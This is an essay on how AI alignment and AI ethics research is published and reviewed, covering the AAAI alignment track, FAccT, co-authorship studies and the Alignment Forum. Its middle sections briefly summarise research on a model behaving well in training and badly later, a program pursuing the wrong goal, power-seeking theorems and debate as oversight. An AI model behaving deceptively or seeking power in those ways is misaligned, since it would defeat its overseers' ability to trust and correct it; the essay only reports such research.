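Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two committees would have disagreed about whether to accept 20 to 25 percent of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

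### A track for alignment at AAAI

One way to change the reviewers' standard is to give alignment papers their own reviewing process inside a big conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did this for its January 2026 meeting in Singapore. In the call for papers, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It listed eight groups of questions:

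- How can developers model the preferences of many different people and make systems follow them?
- How can people supervise and control increasingly capable systems?
- How can systems keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack?
- How can researchers explain a model's workings to different audiences?
- Which policies would spread the benefits and risks of AI fairly?
- How can people control systems that surpass them in some respects?
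- How can researchers evaluate the safety of models and the effectiveness of alignment methods?
- How can affected communities help choose the values that systems follow?

This scope covers much of AI ethics as well as AI safety. Researchers could submit papers on community participation or on superintelligence.

Reviewers judged papers on four criteria. A paper had to address a problem central to safe and aligned AI and discuss earlier alignment research. It also had to offer a new method, perspective or analysis, and evaluate its approach well enough to prove its usefulness for achieving or understanding alignment. A purely conceptual paper could meet the novelty criterion, but the evaluation criterion could count against it if the reviewer didn't accept a careful argument as an evaluation. Requiring papers to discuss earlier alignment research is useful because a reviewer from general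 machine learning may not know what alignment researchers have already tried, but it could also favour insiders who cite one another.

AAAI did not transfer papers between its alignment track and the main one, so authors had to choose one when submitting. Someone with a paper that fell between alignment and ordinary machine learning had to guess which track's reviewers would like it better.

The published proceedings, AAAI (2026), contain 106 papers from the track. Most concern things researchers can measure in existing models, such as training on human preferences, attacks that get round a model's safeguards, and defences against them. Eleven titles mention a benchmark or benchmarking. The track also included work that might have struggled elsewhere. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim wrote about systems for reporting AI incidents, and Ninell Oldenburg and two colleagues wrote about rival conceptions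 of intelligence. Aran Nayebi analysed the theoretical limits on getting people and AI systems to agree. Two papers with Gabriel Recchia as first author concern how people can oversee AI reasoning. The call for papers mentioned superintelligence, but no title does.

Some of the other papers are far from the topics in the call for papers, including one on diagnosing melanoma, one on Chinese essay writing, one on colour perception and one on judging the realism of three-dimensional shapes. "Alignment" has several technical meanings in machine learning, and some authors may have had a different one in mind. If reviewers apply a scope statement loosely, a hiring committee can infer less from a paper in the track about whether someone is an alignment researcher.

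Other conferences now let authors argue for a view without adding an experiment, as long as they submit the work as a position paper. In 2014 NeurIPS told its reviewers to ask whether a submission was complete or "merely a position paper". ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025.

### Where abstract alignment work appeared

During a 2021 debate about founding a journal, some alignment researchers said their more abstract work was hard to get published. Three well-known examples show that this is partly true.

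In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a preprint on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The full paper is more than a hundred pages long, far over the limit at NeurIPS. A short version appeared in 2017 at a conference on rationality and knowledge, whose reviewers include logicians, economists and philosophers.

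In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who may find it easier to spot a flaw in an argument than to answer the question alone. They released the proposal only as a preprint. In 2024 ICML accepted a paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues that proved theorems about a version of debate. The same conference gave a best paper award to Akbir Khan and colleagues, who had tested debate with real models. In their experiment, people answering questions about a story they couldn't read were right 88 percent of the time after following a debate, compared with 60 percent without help.

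The third example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 preprint by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It argues that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which might not be the goal its developers intended. The model could then behave well in training and badly later. In 2022 ICML accepted a paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues that reported experiments on a related problem. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right.

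The conferences thus published related work once someone had a theorem or a measurement, which took three years for learned optimization and six for debate. Part of the delay was technical, because no language model in 2018 could have argued well enough for Khan's experiment. The published versions also claimed less than the original arguments. Langosco's experiment showed a program pursuing the wrong goal, but not that the program was searching for ways to achieve a goal, which was the central idea of the 2019 paper. Someone who read only conference proceedings would have seen the part of the theory that was easiest to test.

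Abstract alignment work could still get into machine learning conferences, especially if it included proofs. In 2016, NeurIPS published a mathematical model of a robot learning what a person wants. In 2021, it accepted theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues suggesting that optimal behaviour often involves keeping options open, which they related to seeking power. In 2024, ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, which is mostly argument.

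A preprint does not show that anyone rejected the paper. There is no public record that the debate proposal or *Risks from Learned Optimization* went through conference review. Both came from organisations that did not require it, and many people read them anyway. A doctoral student who needs publications to get a job would have had more reason to choose a topic that reviewers already understood.

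### Limits on submissions

By 2026, the number of papers that authors could write with AI was a more urgent problem for organisers than abstract papers. AAAI limited each author to ten submissions across the main conference and two special tracks, including the one on alignment. The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged a hundred dollars for any paper that shared an author with another submission.

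The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. The conference makes every submission public under its authors' names, and an author must record a video explaining it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

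A limit on papers per author doesn't limit the number of authors, which may be why the list doubled anyway. If the number of places stays the same, the acceptance rate will roughly halve, and the NeurIPS results suggest that decisions will then become more arbitrary, though they might not if most of the additional papers are bad and reviewers can recognise this quickly.

The limits mainly affect leaders of large research groups, but can also hurt their students. A student whose supervisor has already reached the limit must drop the supervisor's name or wait for another conference. Alignment has relatively few senior researchers, many of whom co-author with a long list of junior colleagues, so a strict limit could matter more there than in an older field.

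Public names may do more harm. In a 2017 experiment at a conference on web search, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers from famous authors, leading universities and leading companies. In alignment, this bias would help staff at the big AI developers and hurt the field's many independent researchers. Employees whose companies won't let them reveal unaccepted work could not submit. The video is a reasonable test of whether someone understands a paper, and an independent researcher with a good argument can pass it, but it is harder for people who speak little English or have a speech impairment.

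Some rules could favour slow, abstract work. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. This limit would not disadvantage someone who had spent two years on one long paper.

Preprints have become a less reliable way around peer review, however. In October 2025 arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post their preprints, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference. It said that AI had made such papers too easy to produce in bulk. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had no experiments or theorems, and a moderator applying that rule in 2019 might have rejected it.

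## How AI ethics gained a conference and grew apart from AI safety

Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems faced the same machine learning reviewers as alignment researchers, but they got a conference of their own much sooner. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop at NeurIPS on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The workshop became annual, and in February 2018 a stand-alone conference on the same subjects met in New York. A year later the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, took on the conference, which is now called ACM FAccT.

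### Why fairness needed more than machine learning reviewers

In 2016 ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high scorers in each went on to reoffend. Both had a point, but Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, soon proved that a score generally can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

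Suppose a program flags defendants it predicts will reoffend. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 400 will. In each group the program flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 400 in the second, 160 of them wrongly. Among people who would not have reoffended, it flags 40 percent in the first group (200 of 500) but 27 percent in the second (160 of 600). Which kind of equality a court owes defendants is a question of law and political philosophy that no theorem can settle, and few NeurIPS reviewers had training in either field.

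The general conferences accepted some fairness research. In 2016 NeurIPS published a paper by Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro that defined a kind of fairness and showed how to adjust a program to meet it. A paper on what employment law requires of a hiring program contains no such method and no performance score. Nobody knows how many papers like that the general conferences rejected, or how many researchers never submitted theirs.

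At the first stand-alone conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Companies and legislators took notice of the audit, even though it didn't improve accuracy, which Langley's 1988 editorial had treated as the main test of a paper.

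### The first four years

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers and extended abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. They counted 61 percent as science or engineering and 30 percent as humanities, social science or arts. About a tenth were legal, about a tenth were philosophical, and a third used qualitative methods such as interviews. Work on law, ethics and social science became more common over the four years.

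Many habits of machine learning persisted after the move, however. Fairness came up in 69 percent of the papers and accountability in only 26 percent. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the procedure itself was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 14 used one on adult incomes and eight used one on German credit applicants. Both datasets come from the UCI repository, which Langley thought had narrowed machine learning. Another 13 used the data on the court program. Only 23 papers used original data.

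Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 replied, so their opinions may not be typical. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the conference 3.95 for exposing people to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how its reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected peer review. Several wanted a separate group of reviewers for each kind of expertise. Another objected that each discipline would then judge only its own papers.

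Some answers suggest insularity. One respondent complained of an echo chamber, and one had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". One respondent feared that FAccT would isolate people who cared about values from the main technical community. Some respondents named safety when asked which other values the conference should take up.

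### Google's sponsorship and the charge of capture

Technology companies sponsored FAccT from the beginning. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares Big Tech's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, reports that Google sponsored the conference in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook each did so in two.

Gebru, who had co-written the face-analysis audit, later helped lead Google's AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after Google objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its security policies. FAccT published the disputed paper in March. That month it also suspended Google's sponsorship and promised to revise its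 sponsorship policy. Michael Ekstrand, one of the sponsorship chairs, said the executive committee had decided that having Google as a sponsor that year was not in the community's best interests. DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, remained on the list of sponsors.

A year later, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that the problem went well beyond one sponsor. It argued that companies took part to show the public they cared about ethics, and that the conference helped them by publishing company-funded studies alongside critical ones as if both were equally independent.

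Their main example was a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on game-like tests. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the software with the company's permission and found that it met an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If half of the male applicants pass, for example, at least 40 percent of the women should. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

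The published paper disclosed all these ties, and its authors said they had worked independently. But FAccT hides authors' names from reviewers and did not require funding disclosures during review that year, so the reviewers may not have known who paid. Wilson also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. That is a reasonable guess, and peer review can't prevent this kind of selective submission because reviewers never see the audits that companies withhold.

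People from technology companies also help run the conference. Microsoft (2022) listed nine of its people on the steering committee that year and one on the executive committee. Barocas, who had started the workshops, was one of the nine. Microsoft also listed 17 accepted papers, about a tenth of the total.

The organisers had published a statement on sponsorship before the dispute, and in 2022 they began asking authors for more detailed funding disclosures. They could also point out that FAccT had published the paper Google objected to, the critique by Young and colleagues, and another attack on the conference, *CounterFAccTual* (Gansky and McDonald, 2022). FAccT also runs a separate track, which it says is meant to connect the conference with journalists, campaigners, artists and others who deal with computing systems. At the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, that track included a fair where activists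 against police surveillance handed out home-made magazines. Google's ethics team had rented a flower shop outside the conference hall for the fair.

Young and colleagues think such concessions help the companies, because critics who take part make the conference more credible. That may be true, but it makes their charge hard to test, since they could count it as evidence whether the conference rejected critics or accepted them. Better evidence of capture would be reviewers favouring work that suited a sponsor. The Pymetrics paper has a clear conflict of interest, but Pymetrics did not sponsor the conference in 2021. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there has been little research on how company money affects academic conferences in any discipline.

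### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and to the 2016 technical agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They trace AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. Ethics researchers commonly complain that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while safety researchers with an engineering background complain that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model.

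To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They used these papers to classify authors in the same way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out people with only one paper.

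They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, but the calculation appears to leave out collaborations with mixed authors, who had used terms from both lists and made up 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors on the map. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. If there were 100 links between the camps, those percentages would imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, without counting any links to mixed authors. If pure authors had paired up at random, about half of their links would have stayed within a camp, so the two groups do keep apart, but they include only about half of the authors on the map.

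When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most connections from their analysis, the share of collaborations within one camp rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of these chains, and that figure fell to zero after they removed 100 authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people.

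The second test doesn't support this very well. The figure also fell to zero in both comparison networks, where they had shuffled the labels or the links at random. One percent of the authors is only about 46 people, so removing the top 100 would eliminate such a group from almost any network. Even before any removals, the best-connected authors were on 53 percent of the chains in the network with shuffled labels, not far below the 58 percent in the real network.

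Another of their measurements makes the gap look smaller. Of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so a random ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

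### What each field publishes

Silva and Oduro (2026) measured what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, which co-authorship doesn't show. In *Whose Safety?*, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

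| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| design attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, which developers use to make models safer, work badly for people who write in African American English. These papers described this as an ethics problem, so a safety researcher building such a filter could easily miss them.

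Safety papers at these conferences also rarely addressed the catastrophes that many people in the field say they fear most. Only 28 covered scheming by models, ways to control untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. But Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of that work appears.

They found that 97.1 percent of safety papers were at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 papers were at the three ethics conferences. This split roughly matches the sizes of the conferences, since the general ones published 97.5 percent of all the papers. Safety papers made up 3.1 percent of the general conferences' output and 3.7 percent of the ethics conferences' output, so the low count does not suggest that safety researchers avoided the ethics conferences. Ethics researchers published about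 two-thirds of their papers at the general conferences.

### How the definition of safety changes the results

The two studies use different definitions of safety. Roytburg and Miller included research on making any model robust or explaining its decisions. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classified work on robustness and explanation for ordinary models separately, as reliability.

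Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. They agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but with only 27 percent of the safety labels, which covered 1,882 papers. They put 31 percent of those 1,882 papers under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and about 10 percent under ethics.

Many people in Roytburg and Miller's safety camp may therefore have had no connection to the community that worries about superintelligence. An engineer who makes image classifiers more robust might never work with an ethicist simply because their subjects have little in common. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition is closer to what people usually mean by the safety community, but it probably makes the growth look steeper, because there were few highly capable systems to study in 2020.

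The language model also had to put each paper into a single class, so a paper that dealt equally with safety and ethics counted as only one. Its instructions were to class research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this partly guarantees their result on race, so they looked at evidence that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms, and 55 percent appeared at the ethics conferences, which published 2.5 percent of all papers.

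The figures on harm to people need more caution. The coding rules did not count a mention of catastrophic risk on its own, or a general reference to "harmful content", as a mention of harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon could therefore be among the 89 percent of safety papers coded as not mentioning such harm.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels with a second language model. Its answers matched the originals on 98 percent of the initial decisions to keep or drop a paper, but on only 85 percent of the later decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main goal. One of the two researchers then judged the cases where any of the main labels differed, and chose the original label 73 percent of the time.

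### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI, which would count both camps' work on harm. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to future catastrophes and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition of safety research should explain why the usual examples belong together, and should help reduce harm. Defining it as work to prevent catastrophes doesn't explain the examples well, since most safety experiments use existing models and would be just as relevant to lesser harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the one that mentioned future superintelligence would count as doing safety research.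 Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. They want ethics and safety research to appear in the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate teams for the two.

One objection to broadening the field is that work on catastrophes would lose out. Proponents reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced the most harm. But this assumes that the community can rank projects by how much harm they would prevent, and no programme committee can do that. A reviewer can't calculate how a small reduction in the chance of extinction compares with fairer hiring next year, and will probably favour work on harms that researchers can already measure. People who think extinction is a real danger therefore have good reason to want reviewers who take it seriously.

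Ethics researchers have their own reasons for staying separate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that their definition leaves out much work on power, legitimacy and justice. For example, if a city lets a company's program decide who gets housing, a legal scholar may ask whether the city had the right to hand over that decision, even if the program makes no mistakes. Silva and Oduro criticize safety research, but they also warn against using their results to absorb research on race into the field on its existing terms.

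Separate fields also make it easier to find competent reviewers. Someone who can check an analysis of a model's internal workings may be unable to judge a set of interviews, and Laufer's respondents were lukewarm about mixed reviewing even within FAccT. A broad definition seems right for deciding whom governments should consult, because governments have to deal with every kind of harm. It is much less useful for choosing a paper's reviewers, because that choice depends more on the paper's methods than on the harm it addresses.

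### Attempts at a shared venue

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has made the most direct attempt to bring AI ethics and AI safety together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and its 2026 proceedings include Roytburg and Miller's study. They praise the conference but note that its call for papers still put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks and mixed review panels. The alignment track at AAAI also invited papers from both fields, though most of those it published were technical.

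*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through IASEAI's 2026 conference, and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 77 said they worked in more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in governance or in social research on technology. Interviewees liked the idea of a shared conference, but some thought this one leaned towards safety. One said "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempts at bridging hadn't quite worked that year. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that a shared conference isn't enough to bring two communities together if one has more funding.

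The first Critical AI Safety workshop met in Copenhagen on October 1 and 2, 2026. PhilEvents' *CFP* invited people to "understand, map, and critique" safety research from outside. The organisers asked whether AI safety is an ideology, where its money comes from and how it recruits. The talks listed on the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) page include one criticising how safety tests treat models as if they were people and another called "AI Safety as an Instrument of AI Hegemony". The programme lists no speaker from an AI developer or a safety organisation.

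A workshop like this can give an insular field the outside scrutiny it lacks, especially when speakers examine particular methods. But the criticism helps safety researchers only if they hear it, and critics who meet without them may fail to correct their own mistakes.

### Whether separate venues caused the split

FAccT's founders were trying to get away from the standards of machine learning, and there is little sign that they also meant to distance themselves from AI safety. By 2018, AI ethics and AI safety researchers already had different founding texts and concerns. A later ethnography describes the separate forums and invited workshops where safety researchers were meeting.

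The publication figures are also evidence against the idea that separate conferences kept the fields apart. As the gap grew, the share of ethics papers at the ethics conferences fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25, when it should have risen if separate venues were the cause. Most researchers in both camps publish at the same general conferences, yet the two camps seldom write papers together.

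Methods and money probably explain part of this. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another gave up a roughly $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. A doctoral student who can finish a benchmark in a few months has little reason to start a project like that with a sociologist, whichever venue might publish it.

FAccT may still have hardened the division by letting reviewers at the general conferences assume that legal analysis, interviews and audits belonged elsewhere, much as CRYPTO's committees could with privacy systems after PETS began. At NeurIPS and ICML, nearly half of the ethics papers concern privacy, which lends itself to theorems and measurements. FAccT and the smaller AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society also publish a good deal on governance, participation and accountability, which machine learning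 conferences rarely accept. But the machine learning conferences may have been just as reluctant to accept such work before 2018. Counting their papers and co-authors from before and after FAccT's founding would help to settle this, but both studies start in 2020.

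## How alignment researchers used forums and invited workshops instead of journals

AI ethics researchers held their first stand-alone conference in 2018. That October, alignment researchers opened a website, the AI Alignment Forum, after a few months of testing. It replaced a smaller site that dated from about 2015, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The Alignment Forum's developers also ran LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, where many alignment researchers were already posting.

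The developers of the AI Alignment Forum wrote at its launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but they now thought an online forum could allow faster and more thorough review. They also wanted a single place where researchers with very different approaches would read one another's work and newcomers could follow the discussion.

### Who may post and who decides

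The forum had 50 to 100 members at its launch, and its managers gave the same range in 2021. Members can post and comment without review. Anyone else can write on LessWrong, and a member or moderator may promote their posts and comments to the forum.

AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* describes another route, which the moderators added in August 2021 to let non-members submit posts directly. The moderators decide within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there whatever they decide. Outsiders can therefore read rejected posts, which they can't do at most journals.

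The Alignment Forum's moderators usually offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved applications said people usually get in by writing comments on LessWrong that members promote, being known to the approver for good alignment work, or attending certain events.

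Votes and comments take the place of peer review. Readers vote posts up or down, which affects how many people see them, and authors build up a score called karma. The forum keeps its own karma, separate from LessWrong's, so that the wider LessWrong audience doesn't decide which alignment posts do well. But a vote comes with no reasons, and it doesn't separate whether work is sound from whether it is interesting, as Bloom wanted journals to do. Nobody has to read a post closely, whereas a journal's reviewers have agreed to read the paper.

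Researchers could post anything on the forum that they might raise with a colleague in the lab. Before launch, the developers asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to read various kinds of post. New theory scored 4.4, machine learning research on alignment 4.2, and informal debate about methods and assumptions 4.1. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive scored 2.2. A journal would probably have rejected most of the informal debate.

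### The complaint about membership

In June 2021 Peter Hase, a doctoral student working on interpretability, published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, which described his attempts to join the forum. He had applied three times since 2020 and never received a reply. He learned how people became members only because Owen Shen, a member, knew a moderator. Hase and Shen had written summaries of 70 interpretability papers. Shen posted them, and Hase couldn't answer comments on his own work.

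Hase had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference. He worried that AI researchers who already considered safety a fringe subject would think less of it if they learned they could join the discussion only through a site about rationality. He also warned that basing membership so heavily on trust could look like an old boys' club.

A moderator apologised and explained that the team never replied to applications, but looked at them when deciding whom to invite. Explaining every refusal would take two or three full-time staff. Hase's trouble with comments was a software bug. The moderator said members were more like curators than authors, because each could promote other people's posts, and that most people with posts on the forum weren't members. Nearly all the researchers consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't use an open forum, because they expected low-quality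 discussion.

The moderator compared membership to a place on a journal's editorial board, which is at least as hard for an outsider to get. That is a fair answer to part of the complaint, but journal editors normally need reviews for their own papers, while the forum's members could publish their own work unreviewed.

The moderator told Hase that he didn't yet meet the standard for membership, but conceded that the team might have a blind spot. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators hadn't followed their work closely. The forum's managers meant to cover every approach, but they judged people partly by the approaches they knew. Commenters on the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* later complained that its recommended reading included nothing on interpretability.

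### What authors gained and lacked

Authors mainly gained speed. A post can draw criticism within hours, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*).

The forum also published work that didn't clearly fit any academic field or journal. One of its first series was *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is about how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, and so can't hold a complete model of that world. Decision theorists and logicians study parts of this problem, but most journal editors would have been unsure how to handle a set of illustrated essays about all of it.

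Thorough review was much rarer. By August 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post on average. Popular posts attracted far more, so many others must have received very few. In a discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one researcher said that commenters on both sites didn't seem very good at engaging with details. Researchers often got their best criticism by privately sharing drafts with people they knew. This criticism was hidden from readers and unavailable to newcomers without contacts.

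A forum post also earned little credit elsewhere. A university hiring committee has no way to interpret karma, and some academics distrusted LessWrong. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Skipping those venues is sensible for someone with a job in the field, but it doesn't help a stranger who wants to check the work or a student who needs publications.

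### The proposed Journal of AI Alignment

In January 2021 *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a post on the forum, proposed a journal to fix these problems. Its editors would include one person from each major alignment organisation and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would work in a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their research helped to align AI, and separately describe any danger in publishing it.

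The journal would publish the reviews next to the papers, and nobody would be anonymous. The proposer thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field, and trusted alignment researchers to criticise their friends' work politely. This was optimistic, since a junior reviewer who hoped to work for the author one day might hold back criticism.

*Idea*, an earlier proposal for an open-access safety journal, listed some reasons not to start one. Preprints might be good enough, and a regularly updated list of reviewed preprints could provide most of the benefit with less work.

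In the 2021 debate, a commenter whom others called Ryan argued that a journal's main purpose is to certify good work, which requires prestige. A new journal would start with very little, and a weak one could embarrass the field. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers for appearing in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Ryan also thought the big conferences were becoming more receptive to safety work. They had added safety keywords, and researchers whose safety papers were accepted would review other submissions under those keywords the next year. Ryan admitted that papers like the ones on logical induction and debate were still very hard to publish, but thought belonging to a prestigious field was worth that drawback.

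Ryan and the proposer wanted different things from a journal. The proposer mainly wanted better feedback, and hoped that employers and funders would ignore where people published, so that nobody would feel pressure to publish for its own sake. Such a journal wouldn't need prestige, but authors and reviewers would have less reason to give it their time. One commenter also doubted that the feedback would be useful, because the only useful reviewer comment across several physics publications had concerned a typo in an equation.

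A commenter, David, feared that a separate journal would cut safety researchers off from the rest of AI and hurt their chances of academic careers. If people wanted a journal anyway, he suggested an overlay journal, which reviews preprints already posted on a public server. The proposer liked this idea and added that the journal could accept longer versions of conference papers. This would let authors keep their standing in machine learning, but it wouldn't help with papers that no conference would take.

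One commenter argued that the plan could drive away the people already working on a topic. People worried about human extinction often chose a topic because it was important and academics neglected it, which usually meant that it had no prestige. If a journal made the topic respectable, those researchers and their funders would move on to something else. But a topic can still benefit if academics take it over from the people who started it. Funders also haven't left the field as a whole. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, even though safety has become a popular subject in university departments. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

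Others suggested easier ways to get reviews. Reviewers could meet on a two-hour call to read the paper and finish the review. Forum users could earn tokens by reviewing posts and spend them on getting their own posts reviewed.

### Ryan's four conditions

Ryan expected the balance to shift within one and a half to three years, and would support a journal once most of these things were true:

- AI safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers on causal inference did in 2021.
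- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who are strongly committed to the field, and about three others with some 10,000 citations each, want to be editors.
- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other top AI venues, compared with about two in 2021.
- There is a better than 20 percent chance that another group will start a similar but worse journal within three years.

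The first condition is probably the closest to being met. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025. That is three times the output of causal inference if that field published about 430 papers in 2021. But statisticians, economists and epidemiologists all work on it, so a broad count of its papers could be much higher.

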